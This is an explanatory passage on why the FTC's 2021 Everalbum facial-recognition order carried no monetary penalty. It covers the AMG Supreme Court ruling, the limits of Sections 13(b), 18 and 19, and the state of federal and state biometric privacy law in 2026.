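In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December the FTC voted 2-0 to set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which had barred the company from offering an AI tool for writing customer reviews. Inside Privacy, a law blog, called this the agency's first action to implement the plan. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), an August review of the agency's AI cases, lists no other order as set aside. There is no public sign that the FTC has reopened Everalbum's order, which is due to run until May 2041.

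The reasoning in Rytr would not easily apply to Everalbum. The FTC decided that the complaint against Rytr had not described a violation of Section 5, because it rested on what customers might do with the tool. The complaint against Everalbum concerns the company's own false statements, which the current FTC still treats as deception. Paravision also has little reason to ask for a change, because it sells nothing to consumers and setting the order aside would not bring back the models it says it deleted.

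## Why did Everalbum pay nothing, and could it be made to pay today?

The FTC might have wanted Everalbum to pay a civil penalty to the government, refund its customers, or surrender its profits. In January 2021 the agency had no way to get a civil penalty. It could still have asked for refunds or profits, but Ever was a free app, so there was little to refund. The agency also never published an estimate of what the company had earned from its models. In April 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's usual way of obtaining refunds or profits.

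### No fine for a first offence

The FTC cannot seek a civil penalty under Section 5 the first time a company deceives people. It can seek one when a company violates an existing order, a formal FTC rule or one of several more specific laws, which is why it could fine Facebook and YouTube in 2019. The FTC had never brought a case against Everalbum, and it charged the company only under Section 5.

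The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that knowingly does something the agency has already condemned in a case against someone else. Chopra cited a paper he had co-written in October 2020 that called for reviving this power. The power would have been hard to use against Everalbum, because the earlier decision has to come from a contested case and the FTC had settled nearly all its privacy cases.

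The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, generally supported the order in a public comment dated 23 February 2021, but criticised it for not making Everalbum pay. In its reply of 6 May, the FTC (2021) agreed that civil penalties "can be an effective deterrent" for privacy violations. It said that it could not seek them for a first offence and that it wanted Congress to change this.

The reply was correct about penalties but did not explain why Everalbum had paid no refunds and surrendered no profits. Those remedies depended on a different part of the FTC Act.

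### The power the FTC was about to lose

Section 13(b) lets the FTC ask a federal court for a "permanent injunction", an order to stop breaking the law. For about forty years the agency also used it to get money, and most appeals courts that considered the practice accepted it. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes Section 13(b) as the FTC's main way of getting money for first-time violations.

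The case that ended this concerned Scott Tucker, whom a court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion after his companies deceived people about the cost of payday loans. The Supreme Court heard his appeal on 13 January 2021, two days after the FTC announced the Everalbum settlement. On 22 April, in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), it ruled unanimously that Section 13(b) does not authorise refunds or surrendered profits. The justices reasoned that an injunction governs future conduct, and that Congress would hardly have set strict conditions for monetary relief in a separate section if the FTC could already get the money without meeting them. The Everalbum order became final two weeks later.

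*Everalbum Settles FTC Claims Alleging Deceptive Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, a note from the time by the law firm Perkins Coie, mentions the pending appeal in explaining why the settlement included no money. The appeal must have weakened the FTC's bargaining position, but it did not rule out a payment, because the federal appeals court covering San Francisco, where Everalbum was based, had upheld the FTC's use of Section 13(b) in Tucker's own case.

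On 2 February 2021, the FTC announced that Amazon would pay $61.7 million to settle charges that it had withheld tips from delivery drivers. Like Everalbum's, this was an administrative case. Slaughter (2022), in *Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter Joined by Chair Lina M. Khan*, pointed out that the parties had reached the Amazon settlement while the FTC could still seek money under Section 13(b).

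The FTC could calculate how much money the Amazon drivers had lost, but Everalbum's users had lost control over pictures of their faces, which has no obvious price. Making Everalbum surrender profits would have fit the case better, but the FTC would have had to work out how much of the company's income came from the alleged deception, and that deception was only loosely connected to the training of the models. These difficulties probably mattered at least as much as the pending appeal, though the FTC never gave its reasons.

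### Slaughter's response to the ruling

Slaughter was far more outspoken about *AMG* than about the lack of a payment from Everalbum. In a statement the FTC published the day of the ruling, she said the court had "ruled in favor of scam artists and dishonest corporations" and asked Congress to restore the agency's power. The FTC said it had obtained $11.2 billion in refunds through Section 13(b) over five years.

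A year later Slaughter estimated that consumers had missed out on more than $1.5 billion. One of her examples was LendingClub, a lender that the FTC accused of charging hidden fees. The company had collected over $1.5 billion in those fees and settled for $18 million after the ruling. In 2021 the House had passed a bill to restore the power, and Slaughter called on the Senate to pass it too.

TechFreedom (2021), a technology policy think tank, urged senators not to do this. It argued that the FTC had used Section 13(b) to avoid the conditions Congress had set for monetary relief, and that doing so had lowered the standard of proof. The argument is fair for first offenders, who may not have known that their conduct was illegal, but it is less persuasive for a company that promises to delete people's photos and then keeps them.

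### What Section 19 still allows

Section 19, which the ruling did not change, sets the conditions. According to the statute's text in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the FTC must first obtain a final order against the company. It can then sue, but must convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". The court can order refunds, damages or public notice of the violation to redress injury, but not to punish the company.

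The FTC has won money this way. Kelley Drye's *What If . . . Section 19 of the FTC Act* describes the FTC's case against Figgie International, which had exaggerated how well its heat detectors would protect people in a fire. After the order against Figgie became final, a court awarded customers millions of dollars. But those customers had paid for heat detectors, while Ever's users would have had to rely on damages for some other kind of harm. Section 19 does not let a court take a company's profits simply because it made them unlawfully.

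It is also too late to use it against Everalbum. The FTC has three years from the violation to sue, or one year from the final order if it began its administrative case within those three years. The practices in the complaint ended in 2019 and the order became final in May 2021, so both periods ran out in 2022. Slaughter criticized the three-year limit as especially harsh on a scheme's early victims, whose complaints often start the investigation.

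### How much was the model worth?

In *FTC Data Privacy Enforcement* (2020), a speech given three months before the Everalbum settlement, Slaughter acknowledged that monetary relief is harder to design when people spent "little to no money" on a service. She wanted the FTC's economists, who usually estimated the harm to consumers, to estimate the company's gains as well, including growth, goodwill and competitive advantage. They would then calculate what it would take to make the violation unprofitable, both for the company and for others tempted to copy it.

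Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free photo app secretly trains a model on its users' pictures. The company saves the $2 million it would have spent on suitable pictures and makes another $3 million in profit by getting to market early. It has gained $5 million, but there is nothing to refund because nobody paid for the app.

Even taking the whole $5 million profit might not deter the company. If it has a 50% chance of getting caught, it can expect to lose only $2.5 million on average, so it would still come out ahead unless the payment exceeded $10 million. Surrendered profits are capped at $5 million, and the rest would have to come from a civil penalty, which the FTC cannot seek for a first offence. Even if Slaughter's economists had calculated the right amount, the agency could not have collected it.

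If the FTC could get neither refunds nor direct notice to consumers, Slaughter wanted it to try other remedies, such as admissions of liability, education campaigns and "disgorgement of data". She had described this last remedy as a fallback a few months before she praised a similar one, the deletion of Everalbum's models. She also accepted that tougher demands might mean fewer settlements and more time in court.

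### The $1.56 billion ceiling

The order did expose Everalbum to fines of up to $43,280 for each future violation. If the company had kept the photos from the roughly 36,000 deactivated accounts in breach of the final order, and a court had treated each account as a separate violation, the maximum fine would have been about $1.56 billion (36,000 × $43,280).

The $43,280 is a maximum per violation, and judges consider things like the harm done, the company's good faith and its ability to pay, so no court would simply multiply it by the number of installations. It is also unclear what counts as one violation. A misleading help article could be a single violation, with a ceiling of $43,280. If each of the app's 12 million installations counted separately, the ceiling would be about $519 billion, which is absurd for a start-up with a free photo app.

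Everalbum could have owed a penalty only for breaking the order after it took effect, not for what it had already done. The FTC has not publicly accused the company of breaking the order.

### Could the FTC have written a rule?

Chopra said Everalbum paid no penalty because the commissioners had never turned their privacy settlements into a rule, as Section 18 of the FTC Act allowed them to do. The FTC can seek penalties from companies that break such a rule. It can also sue them for redress under Section 19 without first obtaining an order or proving dishonesty.

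He was right about the law. But the rule would have had to be in force before Everalbum broke it, and the misleading help article appeared in July 2018. All five commissioners who voted on the settlement took office in 2018. If the FTC missed its chance to fine Everalbum, their predecessors were mostly at fault.

Slaughter also wanted the FTC to make rules under Section 18, a power she had called for reviving in her October 2020 speech. She and colleagues later described it as "slow and imperfect" but available. To use it, the FTC has to publish an advance notice, inform Congress and hold hearings on disputed facts, none of which an ordinary federal rule requires. In July 2021 the agency removed some extra steps it had imposed on itself.

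In August 2022 the FTC began work on a rule about commercial surveillance, meaning the collection and use of people's data for profit. According to Sidley's *FTC ANPR Notice Explores Wide-Ranging Topics for Privacy and Cybersecurity Rulemaking* (2022), the commissioners voted 3-2 to publish the first notice, with Slaughter in the majority. In *The FTC's Privacy Rulemaking*, the law firm Kelley Drye predicted "a long road ahead" and noted that the FTC had not yet decided whether to write a rule. More than four years after starting work, the FTC still has not issued one. In January 2026 the head of its consumer protection bureau, Chris Mufarrige, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its rulemaking plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026).

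Chopra had asked for something narrower than the 2022 notice, which covered much of the data economy, so this does not quite refute him. A narrow rule can move faster. In December 2021 the FTC began work on a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, and it took effect in April 2024. But even a finished rule can fail in court. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* reports that in July 2025 an appeals court struck down the FTC's 2024 "click to cancel" rule on subscriptions because of procedural errors. The agency started again in March 2026.

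### The law in late 2026

A company that did today what Everalbum did would probably still pay the FTC nothing for a first offence. Congress does not appear to have restored the power that the agency lost in *AMG*. It has given the FTC a new role enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove certain sexual images within 48 hours of a victim's request (FTC, 2026). That requirement would not help people when a company trains a facial recognition model on their family photos.

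Representative John Joyce introduced a broader bill, the SECURE Data Act, on 22 April 2026 (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, *SECURE Data Act*). It would stop companies from using personal data for purposes they had not disclosed, unless the consumer consented. The National Law Review reports that violations would count as violations of a Section 18 rule, which would allow penalties for a first offence. But in September, Quinlan (2026) reported in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* that experts thought a federal privacy law was highly unlikely to pass this year.

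For now, state law is the more serious financial threat. Illinois's biometric privacy act lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without showing that they lost money. If 10,000 users of a free app won $1,000 each, the company would owe $10 million, even though refunds would be zero. Perkins Coie counted nearly 900 proposed class actions under the act by early 2021. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person in the same way have counted as one violation for damages.

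In Texas, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion over a Facebook feature that recognised faces in users' photos, much as Ever's "Friends" did. Everalbum also ran facial recognition by default in both states until May 2018, but any claims from that period have probably expired.

The SECURE Data Act could weaken these protections. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *U.S. House Committee Releases SECURE Data Act* (2026), it would override state laws that relate to its provisions. State attorneys general could seek damages under the federal act, but individuals could not sue. The bill would give the FTC the first-offence penalties the agency requested in its letter to the World Privacy Forum, but might well end Illinois residents' right to sue, the kind of loss Chopra had warned about.
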